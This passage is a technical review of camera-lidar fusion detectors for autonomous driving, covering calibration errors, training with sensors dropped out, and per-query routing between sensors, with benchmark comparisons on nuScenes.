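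Song and colleagues say that small objects are the most sensitive to misalignment, as the geometry predicts, but their results are more mixed. Misalignment lowered BEVFusion-MIT's score by 14.3 points on trucks and 13.6 on motorcycles but only 2.1 on pedestrians. Lidar alone detects pedestrians well, so a detector may depend less on images to find them.

### Flexible sampling around objects

Deformable attention is a more general way to loosen the link between lidar and image. The network predicts a few positions near the projected one, reads the image features there and weights them. In principle it could learn to read slightly to the left when a camera has turned, but only if the training data contain such errors. BEVFormer-M gathers its image features with deformable attention, and it lost as much as BEVFusion-MIT in the table above.

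In PoIFusion, Deng and colleagues represent each object query as a 3D box and sample features around it, starting from its centre and eight corners. The network adjusts the box, shifts each of the nine points separately, projects them into the image and the BEV grid, and reads the features at each position. It repeats this six times, refining the box each time.

PoIFusion can shift its points to compensate for boxes that are in the wrong place or fit the object badly. This can't undo a calibration error, because the network shifts each point in 3D before projecting it into both views. A shift that brings the point back onto a pedestrian in the image also moves it off the pedestrian in the lidar grid. Any tolerance PoIFusion has probably comes from spreading nine points over and around the object, so that some still land on it. That would fit its small losses when cameras are displaced by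 a few centimetres, but rotation remains untested.

### Training on misaligned data

A simpler approach is to show the network wrong calibrations during training. Kårefjärds and colleagues designed a new fusion step with extra layers for absorbing offsets, and trained one version of it with a small amount of calibration noise in the last of six epochs (mAP):

| Fusion step | No error | 1 m | 1° | 3° |
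| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in BEVFusion-PKU | 57.2 | 49.2 | 54.5 | 46.4 |
| New step | 55.8 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 44.1 |
| New step, trained with noise | 56.3 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 49.4 |

Without noise in training, the new layers are no better than the old ones at 1 degree of misalignment and worse at 3. Nearly all of the improvement comes from one epoch of training on noisy data. Kårefjärds and colleagues didn't train the BEVFusion-PKU step the same way, so the old design might do just as well with noisy training.

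Training with noise slightly improved the score on clean data here. But Song and colleagues found that random misalignment in training made UniAD and FusionAD, two networks that turn sensor data into a planned path, more robust to severe errors but noticeably worse on clean data. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since a network trained often on badly misaligned images could learn to rely on them less.

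### Reducing the weight of the camera

A detector can also tolerate misalignment by relying less on the camera. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) does this for panoptic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every lidar point and separates individual objects such as cars. UP-Fuse estimates how unreliable the camera features are at each position and scales them down accordingly.

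According to Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, UP-Fuse stays 4.5 to 12.6 points ahead of its rivals when the calibration rotates. The range appears to describe different rivals at the largest error tested, 5 degrees, and not a lead that grows with the error. At 5 degrees, UP-Fuse loses 4.4 points and the strongest rival, IAL, loses 8.3:

| Network | Lidar only (PQ) | Both sensors, aligned | Both sensors, 5° error |
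| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | about 76.3 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | about 71.8 |

The 4.5 points are the difference in the last column. UP-Fuse still gains a little from its misaligned cameras, whereas IAL would score higher without its cameras. But the lidar-only version of IAL scores slightly higher than UP-Fuse does at 5 degrees of misalignment.

Mohan and colleagues credit the reliability estimate for this result. This explanation is plausible but not well established. The network computes the estimate from camera features alone, and it learned to do so from examples of visual damage such as noise, fog and missing images. A camera that has turned by 5 degrees still delivers a clear image. The paper tests the estimate on five kinds of visual damage but not on rotation, so some of the tolerance may come from other parts of the design, such as deformable attention.

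### What neither approach can fix

Online calibration fails under fast vibration. At ten sweeps a second, a search over 20 consecutive frames spans two seconds. A loose camera may swing back and forth many times in that period, so the search finds an average position at best. A detector that tolerates misalignment processes each frame separately, so only the size of the error affects it, not how quickly the error changes.

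Scenes without clear structure are also mainly a problem for calibration. Zhu and colleagues left forests and heavily vegetated areas out of their training data, and kept a generated scene only if more than 5% of the image's pixels lay on depth edges. An empty motorway may not meet that threshold. If the drift is slow, recalibration can wait until the car reaches a better scene. A detector like GraphBEV should be less affected, because neighbouring points on a flat surface have similar depths and picking the wrong one makes little difference.

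Large errors limit both approaches. On nuScenes, neighbouring lidar points are roughly a third of a degree apart along a beam, and the beams are more than a degree apart. GraphBEV's eight neighbours therefore reach only about one degree to each side, and the correct depth may lie outside that range when the misalignment is larger. Searching more widely doesn't help, since raising the number of neighbours from 8 to 25 lowers GraphBEV's score on misaligned data by three points. UP-Fuse can reduce the camera's influence to zero, but it is then a lidar-only network. A sensible combination would be a calibration network that reduces a 10-degree error to 1 or 2 degrees and a detector that tolerates the rest.

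Neither approach helps if the lidar has slipped on the roof. Online calibration would align the cameras with the displaced lidar, and GraphBEV treats the lidar grid as more accurate. The sensors would then be aligned with each other, but the boxes would still be misplaced. Correcting this requires a reference outside the camera–lidar pair, such as the car's direction of travel.

The hardest case is a frozen stream with valid timestamps, in which faulty software keeps sending the same image stamped with the current time. Synchronisation software accepts the image because the times match, and motion compensation does not adjust it because the apparent delay is zero. A calibration search will detect the mismatch between image and lidar, but the mismatch varies from object to object, so no single rotation can remove it. Song and colleagues list unsynchronised sensors among the causes of misalignment,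 but the only noise in their detection tests is projection error. A detector could not tolerate a frozen image for long, because moving objects get further from their positions in the image with each lidar sweep.

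## Can one network work with either sensor missing?

A single network can detect objects with both sensors, with cameras alone or with lidar alone if it is trained on all three cases. Even designs built for missing sensors score close to zero when the lidar fails unless they are trained this way. With this training, they roughly match a lidar-only detector when the cameras fail, but score at least about two points of mAP below a camera-only detector when the lidar fails.

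### Training with missing sensors

For each example, sensor-dropout training randomly gives the network data from both sensors, only the cameras or only the lidar. The annotated boxes stay the same, so the network has to find the same objects with whatever data remain.

Yan and colleagues, who call this masked-modal training, used both sensors in half of CMT's training examples, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same proportions. *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses each case in a third of the examples and starts from a network already trained on both sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) uses a dropout probability of only 0.15.

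Wang and colleagues also tested how much the proportions matter. They kept both sensors in half of the training steps and divided the other half differently (mAP on nuScenes):

| Steps with cameras only | Steps with lidar only | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 63.2 | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 | 35.8 | 57.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
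| 12.5% | 37.5% | 63.8 | 33.2 | 58.3 |
| 0% | 50% | 60.8 | 3.0 | 55.9 |

A UniBEV network that never trains on cameras alone scores only 3.0 without lidar. Using cameras alone in one training step out of eight raises that score to 33.2, and quadrupling the share of camera-only steps adds less than three points. Lidar-only training is less necessary, since the network scores 45.5 on lidar alone without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fusion network relies on the more informative sensor, so it learns good lidar features even when images are present.

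They settled on equal shares of camera-only and lidar-only training samples. For use in a car, making 37.5% of the samples camera-only looks like at least as good a choice. It scores 0.8 points higher without lidar, where the losses are largest, but 0.4 points lower without cameras and 0.2 points lower with both sensors.

Training on incomplete data mostly hasn't lowered detection accuracy when both sensors work. CMT's score with both sensors rose from 69.1 to 70.3 mAP and MetaBEV's from 67.4 to 68.0, though MetaBEV's gain may come from the extra training. One possible reason for such gains is that a network never trained on cameras alone learns to neglect the images. In the table, the network trained that way has the lowest score with both sensors.

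Sensor-dropout training made MetaBEV worse at map segmentation, where the network labels the ground around the car as road, walkway and so on. Its score fell from 70.4 to 68.5, and a longer training run recovered only 0.7 points.

### Fine-tuning on simulated faults

Yu and colleagues tried broader training by taking a trained MVX-Net and training it further on the failures in their own benchmark. Damaging every training example hurt accuracy on clean data, so they left some examples clean and applied one randomly chosen failure to each of the others.

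| MVX-Net on nuScenes-R | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data (mAP) | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| Mean over camera failures (mAP) | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Mean over lidar failures (mAP) | 26.4 | 24.6 |
| Overall retention ratio | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Scores improved only under camera failure and got slightly worse under lidar failure. This fits MVX-Net's early fusion, which can't use images where there are no lidar points. Dividing the new average by the old clean score gives 0.67, so about a third of the rise in the overall ratio comes from the lower clean score.

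On Waymo-R, the reported ratio also rises by 0.06 after fine-tuning, from 0.74 to 0.80, but most of that appears to be an averaging error. The 0.74 matches the mean of all seven failures, while the 0.80 matches only if object failure is left out. Averaging over the same failures in both cases gives a rise of 0.01 to 0.02.

Ge and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two designs, which makes it more informative. They trained BEVFusion-MIT and MetaBEV on data with randomly varied faults and tested both again (NDS):

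| Test | BEVFusion-MIT, before | BEVFusion-MIT, after | MetaBEV, before | MetaBEV, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120° of lidar | 41.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 54.3 |
| 4 lidar beams | 58.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 54.6 |

With a restricted lidar view, training on faults improved MetaBEV by 7.3 points but BEVFusion-MIT by only 1.0, so a network's design limits what it can learn from such examples. With only four lidar beams, both networks did worse after this training than before. Ge and colleagues don't explain why, but the result is a reason not to assume that training on a fault always helps.

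### CMT: one position code for both sensors

CMT represents the images and the point cloud as tokens, which are feature vectors that each describe a small patch of an image or a cell of the lidar's BEV grid. The network puts all tokens in one list. The list itself contains no information about where in the scene each token belongs, so Yan and colleagues add a position code to every token:

1. An image token could belong to any distance along its line of sight. The software picks a series of depths along that line and uses the calibration to convert them to 3D points in lidar coordinates. A small network, $\psi_{im}$, turns these points into a code.
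2. A lidar token already has a place on the ground plane. A second small network, $\psi_{pc}$, encodes the position of its cell.
3. Each object query starts from an anchor point in 3D space. The software projects the anchor into the images and the BEV grid, encodes both positions and adds the codes:

$$\Gamma_q = \psi_{pc}(A_{pc}) + \psi_{im}(A_{im})$$

A query anchored 20 m ahead of the car can therefore match both the lidar token for that spot and the image tokens whose lines of sight pass through it. It collects information from them by attention. In the standard form, the result for a query q is

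$$z = \sum_{j \in \text{tokens present}} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D}}\right) v_j$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors computed from token j, and D is their length. The softmax makes the weights add up to 1 over whatever tokens are in the list. If the lidar fails, the list is shorter and the calculation still works, with no gap to fill with zeros. CMT's queries also don't come from a lidar heatmap, so they exist without lidar points, unlike TransFusion's.

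All this makes detection without lidar possible, but the network also has to be trained for it. CMT scored 0.0 mAP on cameras alone with ordinary training and 38.3 after sensor-dropout training.

Even with a shared code, CMT finds positions mainly through lidar. In a shorter training run tested with both sensors, omitting the lidar part of the queries' code lowered mAP from 64.1 to 55.4, while omitting the image part lowered it only to 62.6.

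*CrossRay3D* (2025) develops the same idea. It treats each query as the point where a camera's line of sight meets a vertical line through the lidar grid. It scores 70.0 mAP with both sensors, 66.5 without cameras and 34.0 without lidar. CMT scores lower without cameras (61.7) but higher without lidar, possibly because it uses larger images and a stronger image encoder.

### MetaBEV: queries that read whichever grid is available

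Like BEVFusion-MIT, MetaBEV first computes a camera grid $B_c$ and a lidar grid $B_l$. It then creates a third grid, $B_m$, of 180 × 180 learned queries, one for each patch of ground, instead of stacking the first two. Each query collects features from $B_c$, $B_l$, or both, depending on which are available.

It does this with deformable attention. For a query at position p,

$$\mathrm{DAttn}(B_m, p) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h \left[\, \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{x}_{hk}\; W'_h\, x\big(p + \Delta p^{x}_{hk}\big) \right], \qquad X \subseteq \{B_c, B_l\}$$

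H is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation, and K is the number of positions each head samples in each grid. $\Delta p$ gives the offsets of those positions from p, A gives their weights, and $W_h$ and $W'_h$ are learned matrices. The superscript x indicates that a separate small network for each sensor computes the offsets and weights from the query, so MetaBEV can sample the camera grid, where depth is uncertain, differently from the lidar grid.

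If the lidar fails, X contains only $B_c$ and the lidar terms drop out of the sum. Four such layers update the queries in sequence. Two more layers let the queries exchange information with each other, and a detection head turns the result into boxes.

As written, the equation doesn't rescale the remaining terms, so the size of the result changes when a sensor is missing. That may be one reason MetaBEV scored only 2.9 mAP without lidar after ordinary training. After sensor-dropout training, it scored 39.0.

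### UniBEV: two grids built the same way

MetaBEV and both versions of BEVFusion predict depth to place camera features on a ground-plane grid, a step that lidar features don't need. Wang and colleagues argue that building the camera and lidar grids differently leaves them poorly aligned, which makes it harder for one detection head to work with either grid alone. UniBEV therefore builds both grids with the same procedure.

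Both sensors share a grid of 200 × 200 learned queries. For each cell, the software places reference points at several heights and projects them into the camera images. Deformable attention then samples the image features around those projections and sums them. A matching encoder does the same with the lidar's feature map. After three layers, each sensor has a BEV grid of the same size with 256 channels. The camera branch does not explicitly predict depth.

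UniBEV merges the grids by a weighted average, with one pair of learned weights for each channel i:

$$F = \bar{A}_C \odot F_C + \bar{A}_L \odot F_L, \qquad \bar{A}_C(i) = \frac{e^{A_C(i)}}{e^{A_C(i)} + e^{A_L(i)}}, \quad \bar{A}_L(i) = 1 - \bar{A}_C(i)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying every value in a channel by that channel's weight. When only one sensor is present, the software normalises over that sensor alone, so its weight becomes 1 in every channel and its features reach the detection head without being scaled down. Stacking the grids would instead fill half of the channels with zeros.

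In the trained network, the lidar weights add up to 149.9 out of 256, so lidar supplies about 59% of the average, though the cameras have more weight in some channels.

The merging rule matters little. With the same dropout training, UniBEV scores 34.4 mAP without lidar when it stacks the grids, 35.1 with a plain average and 35.0 with learned weights. Giving each sensor its own queries instead of shared ones lowers the score by only 0.1.

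### Comparison with single-sensor detectors

Park and colleagues list UniBEV, MetaBEV and CMT side by side. The last two rows add newer designs, with MambaFusion's scores calculated from the percentages that it retains (mAP on nuScenes):

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
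| CrossRay3D | 70.0 | 34.0 | 66.5 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | about 50 | about 64 |

The ordinary fusion detectors in Park and colleagues' comparison scored between 0.0 and 0.2 without lidar, so this is a large improvement. MambaFusion has the highest score, 50, but unlike the other designs, it combines eight successive frames, which probably helps it judge distance from images.

The original papers for UniBEV, CMT and MetaBEV report these same scores when the software leaves out the missing sensor's features altogether. A detector whose broken camera keeps sending black images would reach these scores only if something detected the fault and switched off the camera's input.

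The fairest way to apply Yu and colleagues' standard, that losing a sensor should leave a detector no worse than one built for the other sensor, is to use single-sensor versions of the same design:

| Detector | No lidar | Own camera-only version | No cameras | Own lidar-only version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniBEV | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| CMT | 38.3 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| MetaBEV | 39.0 | 49.4 | 63.6 | 64.2 |

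When the cameras fail, all three designs score within a point of their lidar-only versions, and UniBEV scores slightly higher. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs, so all three roughly meet the standard. When both sensors work, all three clearly beat their single-sensor versions.

When the lidar fails, none of them meets the standard. UniBEV falls short by 1.9 points, CMT by 2.3 and MetaBEV by 10.4.

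The gap between MetaBEV without lidar and its own camera-only version is somewhat suspect, because the camera-only version's score of 49.4 is remarkably high. BEVFusion-MIT's camera-only version scores 35.6 with the same type of image encoder and the same image size. Ge and colleagues compare MetaBEV without lidar to this weaker detector, and it does at least as well, though it falls well short of its own camera-only version.

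The newer designs are harder to judge. CrossRay3D tests sensor failure on the nuScenes validation set, but reports the score of its camera-only version, 44.9, on the test set. CMT's camera-only version scores 2.3 points lower on the validation set than on the test set. If the difference is similar for CrossRay3D, its camera-only version would score about 42.6 on the validation set, eight or nine points more than the 34.0 its fusion network scores without lidar.

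MambaFusion has no such reference point, but its score of about 64 without cameras is below the 65.1 of TransFusion-L, an older and simpler lidar-only detector from 2022.

Part of the shortfall without lidar may come from how often training used cameras alone. UniBEV reached 36.0 when half of its training steps were camera-only, which closes about half of the gap to 36.9. Wang and colleagues also point to the learned weights, which favour lidar overall.

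*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) criticises CMT for extracting too little geometric information from images when the lidar is missing. The criticism is correct, but the camera-only CMT has much the same limitation, which accounts for most of the fusion detector's drop from 70.3 to 38.3 without lidar. Only 2.3 points of that drop are specific to the fusion detector.

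An engineer could avoid the shortfall by keeping a separate camera-only network as a spare, but it would take up memory, and the car would need time to switch to it unless it ran all the time. UniBEV needs no second set of weights and runs faster on one sensor. On a V100, an older data-centre GPU, it processes 1.6 frames a second with both sensors, 2.5 with cameras and 3.9 with lidar. For UniBEV and CMT, losing about two points of mAP seems a reasonable trade-off for not needing a spare network. The choice of camera detector makes a larger difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the camera-only detector BEVFormer-S scored 40.9, nearly six points above UniBEV without lidar.

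### How much comes from training and how much from design?

Several detectors have been tested both with and without sensor-dropout training. The scores for ordinary BEVFusion-MIT come from Park and colleagues, and those after dropout training from Yan and colleagues (mAP):

| Detector | No lidar, ordinary training | No lidar, dropout training | No cameras, ordinary training | No cameras, dropout training |
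| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMT | 0.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | 2.9 | 39.0 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.2 | about 32 | 58.8 | about 63 |

Whether one network can work with either sensor missing depends on how it is trained. BEVFusion-MIT has no special mechanism for handling missing sensors, but dropout training brings it within about four points of its camera-only version. With ordinary training, CMT and MetaBEV fail almost as badly as BEVFusion-MIT, even though they were built to accept either sensor alone.

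The results for BEVFusion-PKU are similar. Wang and colleagues measured 22.6 mAP without lidar when the model was trained with dropout, almost the same as the 22.7 its camera branch reached alone. The setups differ somewhat, but the match supports the view that ordinary training, not the camera branch, caused the model's score of zero.

*SB-BEVFusion* retrains only those later layers. It freezes both encoders of a BEVFusion-MIT network, averages the two grids instead of stacking them, and trains the shared layers that follow on a mixture of inputs from both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone. After three passes through this mixture, the score without cameras rose from 56.4 to 64.5 mAP, almost matching the 64.7 of BEVFusion-MIT's lidar-only version. The score without lidar rose from 1.1 to 20.0, still well below the 32 that Yan and colleagues obtained. This gap suggests that the camera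 encoder has to be retrained too. When an encoder is trained only alongside lidar, the network can get depth from the lidar, so the encoder's own depth estimates don't have to be good.

To compare designs, Wang and colleagues trained three of them with the same dropout proportions and without data augmentation. They had to rebuild MetaBEV from its description, since its code was not public, and their version scores much lower without lidar than the original. The camera-only score in each row belongs to a detector that places image features in the same general way:

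| Detector | No lidar (mAP) | Comparable camera-only detector (mAP) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 22.6 | 28.1 (LSS) | 5.5 |
| MetaBEV, rebuilt | 25.9 | 28.1 (LSS) | 2.2 |
| UniBEV | 35.0 | 36.9 (own version) | 1.9 |

Without lidar, UniBEV leads the rebuilt MetaBEV by 9.1 points. Wang and colleagues credit this to better alignment between the camera and lidar grids, but the camera-only detectors in the table, which have no lidar grid, already differ by 8.8 points. If LSS, which places image features by predicted depth, is a fair stand-in for MetaBEV's camera branch, then nearly all of UniBEV's lead comes from its better camera detector, and its way of combining the sensors adds a few points at most.

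No study has held the camera encoder fixed and varied the fusion method and the training separately. This accounting also covers only complete sensor loss. Beemelmanns and colleagues found CMT the most robust of five detectors against fog, snow, misalignment and other partial damage, and they credit both its separate tokens and its dropout training. They didn't test CMT without that training, so it's unclear from their results which of the two helped.

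### When part of the lidar's view is missing

Training with whole sensors dropped out also helps when a sensor loses only part of its view. With the lidar's field of view limited to 120 degrees, CMT keeps 62% of its mAP and UniBEV keeps 56%, compared with 30% to 34% for ordinary fusion detectors.

Both could do better. If a detector worked normally in the third of the circle with lidar and as well as it does on cameras alone in the rest, and if objects were spread evenly, its score would be

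$$\mathrm{mAP} \approx \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{no lidar}}$$

| Detector | Expected | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMT | 49.0 | 43.9 |
| UniBEV | 44.7 | 35.9 |

UniBEV's larger shortfall probably comes from its averaging rule. The weights are the same everywhere on the grid, and they shift to the cameras only when the software marks the whole lidar as missing. In a blind sector the lidar still counts as present, so UniBEV averages good camera features with empty lidar features and gives the lidar more than half the weight. CMT's queries can attend less to uninformative lidar tokens, which may explain why it loses less. Newer detectors, including those of Park and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, choose the sensor separately for each object query.

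## Can a network tell which sensor to trust?

A fusion detector can learn to ignore a sensor whose data are missing, even when the gap covers only part of the scene. It is much worse at ignoring data that are present but badly degraded. For example, MoME, a detector that chooses between its sensors for each object query, scores lower with a single lidar beam than with no lidar.

UniBEV's fixed weights can't adjust to a blind sector in the lidar's view. Adaptive detectors estimate how good the data are and adjust the fusion accordingly. Some make one estimate per sensor, while others make one for each place or object.

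### Three decoders and a router

Park and colleagues built MoME on CMT. It has three decoders, which read camera tokens, lidar tokens or both, and a small router network that sends each object query to one of them:

1. Each query has a reference point in 3D space. The software projects it into the lidar's BEV grid and into one camera's image.
2. A mask hides everything except the tokens around those two positions: a window of 5 × 5 lidar cells, about 3 m wide, and one of 15 × 15 cells in the camera's 40 × 100 feature map.
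3. The router, a single attention layer, reads the visible tokens and computes a probability for each decoder.
4. The decoder with the highest probability turns the query into a box. The other two never process that query.

MoME therefore needs 274 ms per frame, only 4 ms more than CMT. Running all three decoders on every query takes 310 ms.

Training has two stages (the paper mentions three but describes two). In the first, which lasts 20 epochs, every query passes through all three decoders, and each decoder has its own detection loss. Both sensors are always present, but the camera decoder reads only camera tokens, so it is trained to detect objects without lidar on every example. Park and colleagues then freeze everything except the router and train it for two epochs, removing the lidar from a third of the examples and the cameras from another third. For every query in a frame, the router's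 target is the decoder that matches the available sensors.

| Test (mAP) | CMT | MoME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No lidar | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Six black images | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| 120° of lidar | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Muddy images | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| 4 of 32 lidar beams | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| 1 of 32 lidar beams | 25.9 | 30.5 |

CMT's single-sensor versions score 40.6 with cameras and 62.4 with lidar. MoME scores higher than each when it has only the same sensor left, so by this comparison it meets the requirement that CMT, UniBEV and MetaBEV missed when the lidar failed. Comparing MoME with its own single-sensor versions would be a stricter test, but Park and colleagues don't report them.

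The router probably contributes little when a whole sensor fails. A weaker router without the local mask does almost as well, scoring 42.3 mAP without lidar and 63.0 without cameras. MEFormer, the detector in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, trains three similar decoding branches and has no router. It loses about 29 points without lidar, which also leaves it near 42.5. The improvement over CMT seems to come from training a camera branch on every example.

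When the lidar's view is limited to 120 degrees, the mask nearly doubles MoME's score, from 25.7 to 50.6. The unmasked score is roughly a third of the clean score, about what MoME would get if the cameras found nothing outside the lidar's view. Without the mask, the router can attend to lidar features anywhere in the scene, so it presumably sent almost every query to the joint decoder, which had never trained on empty lidar features. The masked score is close to the 52 or so expected if the camera decoder took over fully outside the lidar's view.

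### Why not pick the most confident decoder?

A simpler design would run all three decoders and keep the box with the highest confidence for each query. When Park and colleagues tried this, mAP on clean data fell to 33.4, which is worse than using the camera decoder for every query.

They blame the confidence scores. Each decoder learns its own scale, so a 0.6 from the camera decoder may not mean the same chance of being right as a 0.6 from the joint decoder. An overconfident decoder's boxes are chosen too often, and its wrong boxes rank above other decoders' correct ones. The two halves of NDS fit this explanation. The half that comes from mAP drops from 35.6 with the full MoME to 16.7. The half that measures box accuracy drops only from 38.0 to 35.1, so the boxes that match an object are still good.

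Duplicate detections may add to the problem, though Park and colleagues don't discuss them. Within one decoder, the queries learn to detect each object only once. If the final boxes come from three decoders, queries in different decoders can detect the same car, and mAP counts the second box as a false detection.

This failed version averages about 37.7 mAP under sensor failure and 33.4 on clean data, which gives it a retention ratio of 1.13, the highest in the ablation. Removing a sensor apparently helps it by weakening one of the competing decoders.

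Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in SARFusion, which also has three branches. Without a router, it scored 52.4 mAP, against 70.7 for a single fusion branch. MEFormer avoids the problem by combining the branches' results instead of picking one. An attention layer merges the features each branch used to predict its boxes, weighing the distance between box centres, and a new detection head predicts the final box. MEFormer scores 71.5 mAP on clean data, but it has to run all three branches.

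### What the router has learned

Park and colleagues counted where MoME's router sends its queries:

| Condition | Joint decoder | Lidar decoder | Camera decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Six black images | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 120° of lidar | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Muddy images | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
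| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router handles missing data well. When the lidar's view is limited to 120 degrees, a third of the circle still has points, and the router sends 38% of the queries to the joint decoder. With mud on the camera, it sends 15% of queries to the lidar decoder, presumably those that fall behind an opaque spot.

In bad weather, MoME's router behaves almost as it does on clean data. In fog it sends 99% of queries to the joint decoder, which may be reasonable. MoME scores 67.9 mAP in fog, more than the 63.6 it reaches on undamaged lidar alone, so the foggy images must still be useful. The router's choices in snow are harder to justify, because it sends 5% of queries to the camera decoder and none to the lidar decoder, even though simulated snow cuts the camera-only detector DETR3D from 34.7 to 5.1 mAP.

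The clearest evidence that a network can rely on the wrong sensor comes from sparse lidar data. With one lidar beam left, MoME scores 30.5, but it would have scored about 42.5 if its router had sent every query to the camera decoder. The few remaining lidar points were nearly useless, yet the router still sent some queries to decoders that use them.

The same thing happens with cameras. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, tested MoME again with their own set of severe corruptions (mAP):

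| All six images | MoME | BEVFusion-MIT | CMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 63.8 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| 60% covered | 64.1 | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| Rain on the lens | 50.7 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| Very low light | 44.6 | 58.8 | 55.4 |

MoME does well when the images are black or partly covered by opaque patches. In very low light it scores 19 points lower than with black images, and 14 points lower than BEVFusion-MIT, which has no router. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues don't report what share of the queries went to each decoder, but MoME would be unlikely to score so low if its router were sending the queries to the lidar decoder.

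The training explains much of this. The router is trained only on good data and missing data, and the joint decoder only on good data from both sensors, so neither has examples of a sensor that works badly. CMT's single decoder was trained with missing sensors, which may be why it handles rain and darkness better.

Other routers use the same kind of training target. *SpikeOcc* (2026) describes a network that predicts which parts of the space around the car are occupied. Its router is trained to choose the joint expert even when some of the cameras have failed, as long as others still work. A better target might be the decoder that places its box closest to the real object on degraded data. That would teach the router which decoder works best, not just which sensors are switched on.

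*RAF* learns which parts of a camera image are reliable by comparing camera features with features from a frozen lidar–radar network and using their agreement as approximate labels. It can then mark areas spoiled by rain or snow without manual labels. However, the method needs the lidar and radar to be reliable, and the worst weather degrades lidar too.

### Comparing two sensors on one scale

Confidence scores from separate decoders are not comparable, and neither are raw uncertainty estimates from camera and lidar features. *Cocoon* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new example is by comparing it with a set of reference examples.

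They first train a small network to map both sensors' features for each object query into a shared space, where every object class has a central point. A feature that lies far from its class centre is unusual. They measure this distance for a reference set held back from training, and use the results to score new data:

$$P = \frac{\text{number of reference distances} \geq \text{the new feature's distance}}{\text{number of reference distances}}$$

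If an image feature is more unusual than 95% of the reference examples, its P is 0.05. If the lidar feature for the same object has P = 0.5, the camera's share of the total weight is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. A second factor further adjusts the weights according to how stable the nearest class centre is from one decoder layer to the next.

Cocoon's base detector, FUTR3D, weights the two sensors equally and scores 66.2 mAP on clean data and 45.1 when the camera images are blacked out. Cocoon raises the clean score to 66.8 and the blackout score to about 52, a 15% gain. Cho and colleagues also tested a learned gate, a network that outputs one weight per sensor for the whole frame. It did worse than equal weights, scoring 62.3 on clean data and 36.4 in the blackout.

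Cocoon freezes the base detector while training the new parts, but the base detector must first be trained without the reference examples. Cocoon also adds a delay of about half a second per frame. Cho and colleagues suggest ways to shorten it, but a delay that long makes Cocoon of little use on the road.

*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* presents ReliFusion, which gives each sensor a single reliability score between 0 and 1. In pre-training, the network learns to place matching camera and lidar features close together and corrupted ones farther apart, and it computes the scores $C_{cam}$ and $C_{lid}$ from the resulting positions. These scores then scale two attention operations:

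$$F = C_{lid}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{cam} K_{lid}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{lid} \;+\; C_{cam}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{lid} K_{cam}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{cam}$$

Q stands for the features used to search, K and V for the features being searched, and d for their length. If the lidar fails, a low $C_{lid}$ removes the first term, but the second term still uses lidar features, $Q_{lid}$, to find the relevant image features. This remaining dependence on lidar is probably one reason why ReliFusion scores only 24.6 mAP without it. UniBEV, which doesn't estimate sensor quality, scores 35.0.

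The ablation also suggests that the reliability scores are not ReliFusion's most important part (mAP):

| ReliFusion | No lidar | 120° of lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the three added modules | 5.1 | 25.4 |
| With features from earlier frames | 17.2 | 36.6 |
| With two-way attention as well | 20.4 | 40.3 |
| With reliability scores as well | 24.6 | 44.9 |

The scores add four to five points in each test, and earlier frames add 11 to 12. ReliFusion is a complete detector rather than an add-on to an existing one, so using it means training both encoders and the fusion layers.

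### Judging places and scenes

Some information about reliability doesn't depend on the current images. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. Both found 37.8%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the rest. The share found only by the camera detector was 16.8% for traffic cones and 2.9% for trucks.

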